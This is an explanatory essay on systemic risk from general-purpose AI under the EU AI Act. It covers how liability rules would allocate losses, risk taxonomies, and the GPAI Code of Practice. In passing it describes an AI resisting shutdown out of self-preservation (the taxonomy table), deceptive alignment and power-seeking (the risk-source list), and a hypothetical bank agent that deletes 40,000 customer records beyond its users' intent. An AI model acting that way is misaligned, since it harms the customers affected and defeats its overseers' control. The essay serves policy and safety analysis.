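# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI and who should bear their cost

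## What systemic risk means and how the law assigns losses

Systemic risks from general-purpose AI are risks that the most capable AI models will cause large-scale harm to a society or an economy. The term comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) have since sorted the risks into thirteen categories in their review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*.

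Liability law determines who pays for a harm. If no rule shifts the loss to someone else, it stays with whoever suffered it. The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong and gives victims no claim for damages, so older, more general law determines who pays. That law is awkward to apply to systemic risks. Courts usually start from one injury and look for its cause, whereas systemic risks, as Uuk and colleagues describe them, tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

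### From developer to bystander

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, using an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so most businesses rent a model from one that can.

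A customer cannot use a model on its own. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), distinguish the model from the AI system, which combines the model with further components such as a user interface.

A bank might want an AI agent (software that carries out tasks, not just answers questions) to tidy its customer database. Another company, the developer, trains the model and sells access through an API, a connection that lets the bank's software send requests and receive answers. The bank's engineers write the agent's instructions, connect it to the database and give it permission to edit and delete. EU law calls the developer a "provider". Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the AI Act, the bank is both a "downstream provider", because it builds someone else's model into a system, and a "deployer", because it uses that system under its own authority.

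A bank employee, the user, asks the agent to merge duplicate accounts, and the agent wipes the records of 40,000 customers. As a result, one customer's rent doesn't reach their landlord. The customers and the landlord are all bystanders because none of them used the agent, though the customers, unlike the landlord, have a contract with the bank.

How much the developer can do about this depends on how it released the model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study of how American law applies to these models, describes the two main ways to release one. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can monitor how customers use the model, change its behaviour and cut off access. It can do none of this once it posts the weights online, where anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards.

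Every product that runs on a model uses the same weights, so a flaw in those weights is present in all of them. If the model tends to treat "merge" as permission to delete, the bank's agent has that tendency, and so do the agents of a hospital, a payroll firm and several thousand other customers of the same developer. None of these customers introduced the flaw, but thousands of them can face much the same legal claim in the same week because they all deployed one company's model.

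Computer scientists call the general situation algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized it in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because failures happen together. Buying from several developers may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that when language-model agents traded in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company did. Whether this holds outside finance is an open question.

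Raghavan is now among the critics of the worry about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion, where every employer or lender rejects the same person. Their argument concerns decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending, where consistency has some value of its own, so it is less reassuring about a deletion bug.

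### Systemic risk in the AI Act and in finance

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) breaks into three elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.
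- It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the value chain being the line that runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its model.

The deletion of one bank's records would not meet this test. The same deletion at several thousand companies, through a flaw they all inherited from a frontier model, would come much closer. Even then, a lawyer could dispute whether the risk is "specific", since weak models delete records too. The same difficulty affects any risk that comes mainly from wide use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the European Commission's collection of external research on the Act, counts model bias among the risks that reach creates, but a model does not have to be advanced to be biased.

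The Act's recitals explain its articles, and Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and lower barriers to making weapons. The risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy and access to tools. The recital ends with the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

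That last item is close to what the term means in finance, where it is much older. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a board to monitor financial stability, systemic risk is "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the real economy. The danger comes mainly from the connections between firms. One bank's default can leave the banks that lent to it unable to pay their own creditors, and the failure spreads. Under the AI Act, a risk can be systemic without such a cascade if one model is used in very many places, and the risk is to society as a whole rather than to a market. An event would be systemic in both senses if other banks stopped accepting payments from the bank with the wiped records, and then from every bank using the same model.

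Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" in a third sense, only for the effects of widespread AI use across society, such as job losses and weakened human autonomy. They class cyberattacks as malicious use, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid can be a systemic risk under the AI Act's definition but not under theirs. The discussion below uses the AI Act's definition.

### What a claimant must prove

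Most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Tort law aims to compensate the victims of harm and to deter the conduct that causes it, and Haykel (2025) applies both aims to AI agents in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. One aim can be met without the other. A public fund could compensate the bank's customers without making anyone more careful, and a fine paid to the state could deter harmful conduct without compensating them. A damages award does some of both, provided the defendant can pay.

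Negligence is the default rule, and according to Ramakrishnan the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* lists four things the claimant has to prove: the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions, it breached that duty, the claimant suffered an injury, and the breach was the actual and reasonably foreseeable cause of that injury.

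**Duty.** A company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, as an essay in Lawfare explains, but the general duty concerns harm to people and their property. Ramakrishnan finds a duty to prevent pure economic loss (money lost without physical injury or property damage) only in narrow circumstances. The customers' case against the model developer could therefore fail for lack of a duty, because nobody was hurt and it is doubtful that a database entry counts as the customer's property. The customers can still rely on their contract with the bank. The bank will struggle to blame the software, since a court is likely to treat an agent as its deployer's instrument, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The landlord has no contract with either company and probably no claim.

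**Breach** depends on whether it was reasonable for the bank to let an agent delete live records with no human check. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so the bank could still be in breach if every other bank did the same. Voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, can therefore influence a court's decision even though no statute makes companies follow them.

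**Causation.** The careless part of the defendant's conduct must itself have caused the loss. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the customers must show that the tests would have exposed the flaw, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. This may be very hard to prove because large models are so opaque. The law professor Gabriel Weil sees this difficulty as a reason to replace negligence with strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the burden of proof when causation is hard to prove and the carelessness is plain. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, they often presume that the victim would have heeded one. Proof also depends heavily on the logs of what the agent did and why. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat gaps in the record as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled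 the logging.

**Damage.** If the bank restores everything from a backup overnight and no customer loses a cent, there is carelessness but nothing to compensate.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the resulting injuries, even after taking every reasonable precaution. American law reserves strict liability for uncommon activities that create large risks even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to apply it to frontier AI development.

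Database maintenance is far less dangerous than using dynamite, so the bank's customers would need a legislature or a bold court to create a new rule making the bank strictly liable. They could then win by showing that the agent deleted the records and that they lost money as a result, unless the limit on economic loss still barred their claims. The bank's precautions would no longer decide whether it pays, but it would still have a reason to take them, because fewer accidents would mean paying less in damages.

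The main objection to strict liability concerns misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses the lessons to empty someone's crypto wallet. A fully general strict liability rule would make the developer pay for the theft even though the model worked as intended. It might also lead developers to withhold useful functions, because they would bear the full cost of the harm while other people received most of the benefit. This objection is strong against strict liability for everything a model makes possible, but weaker against a narrower rule for cases where the model itself malfunctions. Ramakrishnan accepts that there is an argument for the narrower rule, but he would rather get most of its benefits by making negligence easier to prove.

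Product liability focuses on defects in the product sold. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) presents this as an advantage in AI cases because courts need not examine the developer's often opaque practices. American courts adopted product liability in the mid-twentieth century because injured consumers had trouble proving what had gone wrong inside a factory. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it remained strict for manufacturing defects, where one item leaves the factory different from the rest, but drifted back toward negligence for defects of design and warning. A claimant alleging a design defect must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so nearly every complaint about a model will concern its design or warnings, where the standard is closer to negligence.

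US law also hasn't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, but Ramakrishnan finds no clear answer from the state courts. He adds that the doctrine covers only what a company sells or distributes. The bank built its agent for its own use, so the claim would be against the model developer. The developer would reply that a model is not defective because it deletes records it has permission to delete.

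In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that producers are also liable for defects that arise from what a system learns after release, and that a court presumes a defect when the defendant withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The directive would still do little for the bank's customers, because it covers lost data only if the data had no professional use, and a bank uses its customer records mainly for professional purposes.

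### Several defendants, and damages beyond the loss

Suppose the customers overcome these obstacles. Their losses total $10 million, and the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the bank and 40% to the model developer. Under proportionate shares, which American lawyers call several liability, they collect $6 million from the bank and $4 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they can demand the whole $10 million from either one, and whichever pays must then try to recover the other's share.

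If both companies are solvent, the two rules give the same result. If the developer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt, a $4 million shortfall falls on the customers under proportionate shares and on the bank under joint and several liability. The argument for making the bank cover it is that the bank was at fault and the customers were not. The argument against is that a company with 5% of the responsibility can end up paying for everything, which gives claimants a reason to sue the richest company involved. In AI cases that will often be the model developer. American states are divided between the two rules, and many use a mixture.

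Both rules depend on victims knowing who harmed them, though courts have sometimes allowed recovery without that knowledge. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women injured by DES, a drug that many companies had sold to their mothers during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Victims could face a similar problem if an attacker used a downloaded model, since no developer would have a log of what happened.

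The $10 million in the example is compensatory damages, a sum meant to put the customers back where they were before the loss. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish and deter conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. Most European legal systems do not award them. The bank's customers might get them in an American court if, for example, the developer's own tests had shown the model deleting data without being asked and the company had sold it anyway without warning anyone. Punitive damages add nothing if the company cannot pay even the compensatory award.

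Ramakrishnan also expects them to discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a developer that tests thoroughly and records what it finds creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could help make it liable. He thinks strict liability would not solve this, because proof of bad conduct would still raise the award and the test results would still help claimants prove causation.

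## Thirteen categories of systemic risk found by literature review

How much these liability rules can do depends on what the systemic risks are. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the academic literature on large-scale harm from AI and identified thirteen categories of systemic risk and fifty sources of risk. They use "source" to mean a factor that causes or contributes to a harm.

### From 1,781 documents to 86

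Uuk and colleagues searched two general research databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and one legal database, MyHein. They took their search terms from the AI Act and from a quick reading of eight earlier works on large-scale harm.

In May 2024 the team tested two searches. The broad search matched documents on AI that contained a word such as "systemic" or "existential" and also the word "risk" or "harm", even if the two were far apart. The narrow search required a whole phrase, such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" or "societal impact". Three reviewers screened a sample of titles from each. They judged about 25% of the narrow search's results relevant, compared with 13% of the broad search's, so the team used the narrow search.

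That choice affected what the review could find. The search would automatically pick up most papers on existential risk from AI, but would pick up a paper about automation and wages only if it used one of the phrases. Of the 86 papers in the final review, 18 have some form of "existential" or "catastrophic" in their titles, and none has "jobs", "labour" or "employment".

The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently read every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 112 documents. After a closer look, they dropped 26 of these, including 16 that they judged did not discuss any risks. Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, one of the 16 is a paper called *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

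Some of the remaining 86 papers are not about general-purpose AI. More than half (52) date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. One paper considers the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Uuk and colleagues skimmed the 86 papers for the risks and sources each one mentioned, and wrote that a more thorough reading was under way. They acknowledge that many of the papers were not peer reviewed. They posted the taxonomy on 24 November 2024 as a first version, but no revised version appears to have followed. Uuk's undated talk announcement, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, gives the same figures and calls them "early findings".

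### The thirteen categories

The categories are in alphabetical order because the team did not rank them.

| Category | What it covers | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI systems acting against human interests, because their goals diverge from people's or because people lose control of them | An AI system acquires a goal of self-preservation and resists attempts to shut it down |
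| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions | A faked video of a candidate's speech changes the result of an election |
| Discrimination | Large-scale creation or worsening of inequality and bias | Most employers screen applicants with models that mark down the same ethnic group |
| Economy | Disruption of the labour market, greater wealth inequality, financial instability, exploitation of workers | Automation eliminates jobs faster than people can find new ones |
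| Environment | Effects on the climate and pollution | Power stations burn more gas to supply data centres |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of human rights and freedoms | A government uses AI to monitor everyone's messages and movements |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight, because AI is complex and changes quickly | A regulator finishes its rules for one generation of models when the next is already in use |
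| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the development of AI that can suffer | A company runs millions of copies of a system that can feel pain |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs | Machine-written articles crowd out reliable ones in search results |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and relationships | A generation grows up with AI companions and forms fewer human friendships |
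| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever controls AI | A few companies own the most capable models, and governments come to depend on them |
| Security | Threats to national and international security, including cyberwarfare and arms races | A state uses AI to write a virus that disables another country's hospitals |
| Warfare | Greater effectiveness, or more dangerous failures, of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons | An AI early-warning system mistakes a rocket launch for a nuclear attack |

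The categories overlap. The faked speech belongs under information as well as democracy, and under security too if a foreign intelligence service made it. One sentence appears twice in the review's appendix, quoted under both loss of control and democracy.

Overlap between categories does little harm in a list used for reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a risk may fall under several of its headings, and the catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) groups its entries only to make them easier to search. Overlap matters more when a legal duty or a payment depends on the category. A compensation fund that estimated losses to democracy and losses to information separately would count the harm from the faked speech twice.

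Developers could also exploit unclear boundaries by arguing that a serious risk fits none of the official categories, a possibility Karathanasis (2025) raises in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models specifies only four categories: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

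Some of the thirteen categories are causes or features of harm more than harms in their own right. Weak regulation does damage only by failing to prevent other harms. If a regulator fails to prevent a cyberattack, the failure adds nothing to the victims' losses from the attack. "Rapid development outpacing regulation" appears again among the fifty sources. Irreversibility describes how long a harm lasts.

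The list also doesn't show how likely the risks are. Uuk and colleagues call their work "purely descriptive" and take no position on whether the risks are plausible. Their tables don't show how many papers discuss each risk. Discrimination by algorithms, which has already led to lawsuits, therefore has the same standing on the list as the suffering of AI systems, which may never happen. Setting priorities requires other evidence, such as expert ratings of severity.

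### The fifty sources of risk

Uuk and colleagues list the sources alphabetically as well, though they fall fairly naturally into seven groups.

| Kind of source | Sources |
|---|---|
| What models can do (11) | Automating jobs; replacing people in other roles; modifying pathogens; persuading people; surveillance; trading; recognising patterns in markets; making personal decisions for people; operating at high speed; serving as weapons; having harmful as well as beneficial uses |
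| Flaws in models and their goals (10) | Goals that diverge from human intentions; indifference to human values; deceptive alignment, where a model seems safe until its release; power-seeking; motivations that evolve; lack of moral reasoning; biased or incomplete training data; false output; convincing deepfakes; vulnerability to manipulated inputs |
| How people use AI (8) | Giving models autonomy; weak human oversight; trusting outputs too readily; heavy reliance in critical sectors; widespread use of persuasion tools; advertising; use by totalitarian regimes; access by terrorists |
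| Competition and development choices (7) | Races between developers; competition between states; winner-take-all markets; conflicting design goals; pursuit of superhuman intelligence; high energy use; exploitation of data workers |
| Concentration and connection (4) | Algorithmic monoculture; centralised platforms; dependence on particular providers; interconnected networks |
| Difficulty in seeing, proving or attributing harm (6) | Complex attribution and responsibility; unclear attribution between components; gaps in knowledge; difficulty in recognising harm; opaque models; difficulty in detecting synthetic content |
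| Limits of governance (4) | Development that outpaces regulation; resistance to international law; unpredictable development; combined failures of regulators, managers and operators |

Fifty is probably too high a count, because two of the entries describe models whose goals diverge from what people want and two others concern persuasion. But unlike the thirteen categories, the list includes the obstacles a claimant would meet in court, which makes it useful for questions of liability.

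Uuk and colleagues illustrate these obstacles with quotations almost entirely from one legal paper, *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021). Smuha's "knowledge gap problem" is that people often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and can't establish the causal link even if they do. A job applicant may never learn that software scored the application, let alone why the score was low.

Even people who know about a harm may do nothing, because the loss to each person is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, even if the total is enormous. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. Harm to society as a whole is even harder to recognise. It tends to appear long after the system came into use and, unlike an oil spill, has no visible form. It also usually comes from many repetitions of a practice that would do little damage once.

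Attribution is difficult for a different reason, which is that many people contribute to the result. Smuha distinguishes three levels of this problem, and all three could arise when the bank's agent deletes customer records:

- Within the system, the model, the software that connects it to the database and the database itself may come from different companies, and the fault may lie in how they interact.
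- Within the bank, one engineer wrote the instructions, another granted the permission to delete, and a manager approved the launch.
- Across the economy, thousands of organisations may use similar agents, so that the damage to society comes from all of them together and from none in particular.

Uuk and colleagues list the first level as a separate source, unclear attribution between components, and group the rest under complex attribution. The distinction is useful because courts have better tools for some levels than for others. Joint and several liability can help when two or three known companies contributed to a loss, but it helps little when most firms in an industry contributed and no claimant has a measurable loss.

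Smuha wrote before the current generation of general-purpose models, and her examples are facial recognition, the targeting of voters and automated decisions by public authorities. She reasons from the structure of the law and does not measure how often claims fail. However, her argument depends on opacity, delay and scale, and large models have all three. Lund reaches a similar conclusion about more recent systems in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade. Lund observes that recommending, ranking and nudging are mostly lawful and that their effects build up across a whole population, which makes them hard to connect to a particular company or a breach of the law.

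Smuha draws on environmental law, where governments have long dealt with harm that is widespread and slow to appear. She proposes public impact assessments, an agency to monitor the effects of AI, and a right to challenge public decisions without proof of personal loss. These measures might prevent harm, or at least reveal it sooner. She does not conclude that developers should pay more damages, and her proposals leave open who should bear the cost of harm that happens anyway.

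### Evidence on reliance on a few models

There is more experimental evidence about the dangers of relying on a few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models tend to make the same mistakes. Its data came partly from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

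More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The tests may account for some of this overlap. If an answer key contains a mistake, all the good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Models may also choose the same wrong answer because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. This probably doesn't explain everything, because on both leaderboards, models from the same company shared more errors than their accuracy alone would predict.

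Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If twenty employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of twenty, around 20% of applicants got none.

The comparison with random ranking makes the effect look larger than it is. Employers who judged applicants well would also agree about the weakest ones, and in the simulation they were all filling the same job. A court or regulator would want to know how many suitable people the models exclude that human recruiters would have interviewed, and a random baseline doesn't measure that.

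*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) presents similar evidence from forecasting. On 568 questions with known outcomes, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect the figures. The paper suggests the similarity comes from training on much the same internet text, similar methods of refining models with human feedback, and a common basic design.

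Shared errors could make it harder to hold any one developer liable. In a product liability case, the claimant would most obviously offer a competitor's model as the reasonable alternative design. If that model makes the same mistake, the claimant needs to find another design. But shared errors might help a claim against the deployer, because a bank that knows all the leading models share a weakness has more reason to add a human check.

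### Whether providers should answer for societal costs

In their executive summary, Uuk and colleagues say that systemic risks usually appear gradually, at the level of society and without a single source. They infer from this that providers of AI models and systems "should bear responsibility for potential societal costs". The paper's conclusion repeats the premises but omits the inference.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise about who ought to pay, and a survey of what academics discuss can't supply one. The premise that a harm rarely has a single source even counts against the conclusion, because it makes it harder to explain why one kind of company should be responsible. Many of the fifty sources are largely outside a developer's control, including terrorists, totalitarian regimes, competition between states and slow regulators. And since the review takes no position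 on which risks are plausible, it can't establish how large the costs will be, or whether some of them will arise.

The paper comes close to a better argument for the same conclusion when it compares systemic risks to climate change and "other economic externalities". An externality is a cost that a business imposes on other people without paying for it. Developers that don't pay for the harm their models do to society have less reason to test them thoroughly or to delay a risky release. Making them pay would change that, even where no individual victim could sue.

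The argument from externalities does not determine who should pay. A government pricing carbon can charge the oil company, the power station or the driver. Collecting from the top of the supply chain is simplest because there are fewest companies there, and in AI those are the model developers. But charging only developers would give a bank less reason to set up its AI agent carefully.

The meaning of "responsibility" is also unclear. The sentence contrasts it with "narrow risk identification", so it may mean that providers should study and reduce the harm to society, but not necessarily pay for it. The wording covers providers of systems as well as models, which would include the bank. Even on the broadest reading, the sentence doesn't settle how responsibility is divided between the bank and the developer.

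### Classifying risks by who is responsible

Courts need to know who did what, and the thirteen categories are organised by what goes wrong. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, had already tried the other approach. They sort societal-scale harm from AI with up to five questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
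2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, this is wilful indifference, where a company accepts harm to society as a side effect of profit or influence.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

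The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers use a similar tree of questions to check that they have covered every possible failure. Every case falls into one of the six types. As Critch and Russell point out, covering every case doesn't by itself make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would do the same.

Their questions are useful for liability because they resemble the ones a court would ask. If the developer did not know that its model deleted records without being asked, the loss would fall under "worse than expected", and a negligence claim would depend on whether the developer should have found out. If its own tests had revealed the problem and it sold the model anyway, the loss would fall under "wilful indifference", and an American court might award punitive damages.

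The questions' main weakness is that they concern only the creators, which leaves out cases like a bank that gives a well-made agent reckless permissions. Misuse is also hard to classify. When a criminal uses a company's model to attack a power grid, the answer to the fourth question depends on whether the "creator" is the company, which meant no harm, or the criminal, who did.

Diffusion of responsibility poses the greatest difficulty for liability. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but if they hadn't been, each company could have said that its algorithm would have been harmless by itself. Critch and Russell propose that regulators monitor how such systems interact, because a single company may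 be unable to notice the problem, let alone prevent it.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger body of material. It is a database, based at MIT, of the risks that other classifications mention. It began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025), and the version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026 has 1,725 entries from 74. The repository is not independent of the thirteen categories, because Uuk and Slattery co-authored both.

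The repository's causal taxonomy sorts the entries by actor, intent and timing. Slattery and colleagues found enough information to classify 1,480 of them:

- **Actor:** the sources attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The other 21% involve both or are unclear.
- **Intent:** 35% are intentional and 35% unintentional, with the rest unspecified.
- **Timing:** 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The remaining 25% span both phases or have no clear timing.

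These figures count entries in a database, so they don't measure shares of responsibility. The same risk can be counted forty times if forty documents mention it, and risks that nobody has written about are missing. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, and they have not tested whether other people would classify new risks in the same way.

The larger difficulty for liability is that the actor is labelled either "human" or "AI". The deletion of the bank's records would probably count as an unintentional act by an AI system after deployment, whether the developer had skipped its safety tests or the bank had ignored a clear warning. But a court can't order a model to pay damages, so it has to decide between the companies. The "human" label doesn't separate them either, because it covers developers, deployers and users. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge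 that dividing risks between humans and AI is a simplification, since many arise from their interaction.

The repository is more helpful as a check on what other lists leave out. Besides classifying risks by cause, it sorts them by subject into 24 subdomains, and the average document covers only eight. Fraud and scams share a subdomain in the repository but have no category of their own among Uuk and colleagues' thirteen, even though they cause losses a court can easily quantify. Only 7% of the documents discuss harm from interactions between AI systems, the kind of harm seen in the flash crash.

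## How laws define systemic and catastrophic risk

Lawmakers have to be more selective than a literature review, because companies must test for, report or reduce each risk named in a statute. The European Union defines systemic risk broadly but also has a short list of risks that companies must address. American lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophic risk by a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

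### Recital 110 and its gaps

The AI Act's longest list of systemic risks is in Recital 110, which guides courts but creates no duties. The recital mixes harms with their causes, much as the thirteen categories do. Besides major accidents and the other harms mentioned earlier, it lists damage to public and economic security and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists conditions that influence the risks, including misuse, unreliable models and the ease of removing safeguards. The last part draws on international work and covers weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

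The recital's examples omit the environment, animals and the concentration of power, and they cover job losses only if "economic security" is read broadly enough to include them. An omitted risk can still count, because the list of examples is expressly open-ended. But a regulator who wanted a developer to study job losses would have to argue from the definition in Article 3(65) and show that the losses were specific to the most advanced models.

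### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, only some developers have to assess systemic risks. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations involved in training.

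A developer whose model crosses that threshold must notify the Commission, though it may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) sets out the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, level of autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to a model.

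Counting operations is attractive because a developer knows the figure before release. But the figure is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and it doesn't show who depends on the model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of that code, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urge the Commission to update the threshold or consider more than computing power.

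*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* raises the opposite problem, that the duties may not apply to a small model even if critical infrastructure depends on it. If the bank in the earlier example had built its agent on a small model, the agent could have deleted the same 40,000 records, and these rules would not have required anyone to look for the flaw.

Carey also objects that the developer of a general-purpose model has either all of the systemic-risk duties or none. For AI systems, by contrast, the Act sets several levels of risk and adjusts the duties to match.

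### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list them. The list is in Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. It starts with five types of risk, taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits at least one of them. The examples that follow go beyond Recital 110 and include the environment, "non-human welfare" and the concentration of power.

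A developer that signs the Code identifies risks in two ways. One is an open-ended search. The developer lists risks of the five types that its model might pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which of them are systemic. Every systemic risk must have three "essential characteristics", which are the three elements of the definition in Article 3(65). Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision:

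- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use the model.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Sudden disasters fit this list well. A gradual loss of trust in the news grows with a model's reach and may be hard to reverse, but it is slow and can happen without a small group of people causing it. These characteristics are not compulsory, so a developer could still class the loss of trust as systemic, but it would find the opposite conclusion easier to justify.

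The other way leaves the developer no such choice. Every signatory must treat four specified risks as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
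- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The deletion of the bank's records would probably fall outside all four. An agent that misreads "merge" has departed from what its users intended. The Code lists this as a possible origin of loss of control, but the bank could have switched the agent off at any time. The developer would have to find the flaw through the open-ended search, for which the Code lists unreliable performance among the sources of risk.

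### The Code's legal force after the Digital Omnibus

The Code is voluntary. A developer can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which could have extended the Code to companies that had refused to sign.

That changed with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes the result, but it can no longer give a code general validity. The Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*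 (2026).

A company that hasn't signed the Code therefore still has to assess systemic risks, but it can argue for a different list of risks or method. The Code may still influence that argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and suggested that it could shape expectations elsewhere. If so, a court in a negligence case might treat the Code as evidence of what counts as reasonable care, just as it might treat a voluntary standard from NIST.

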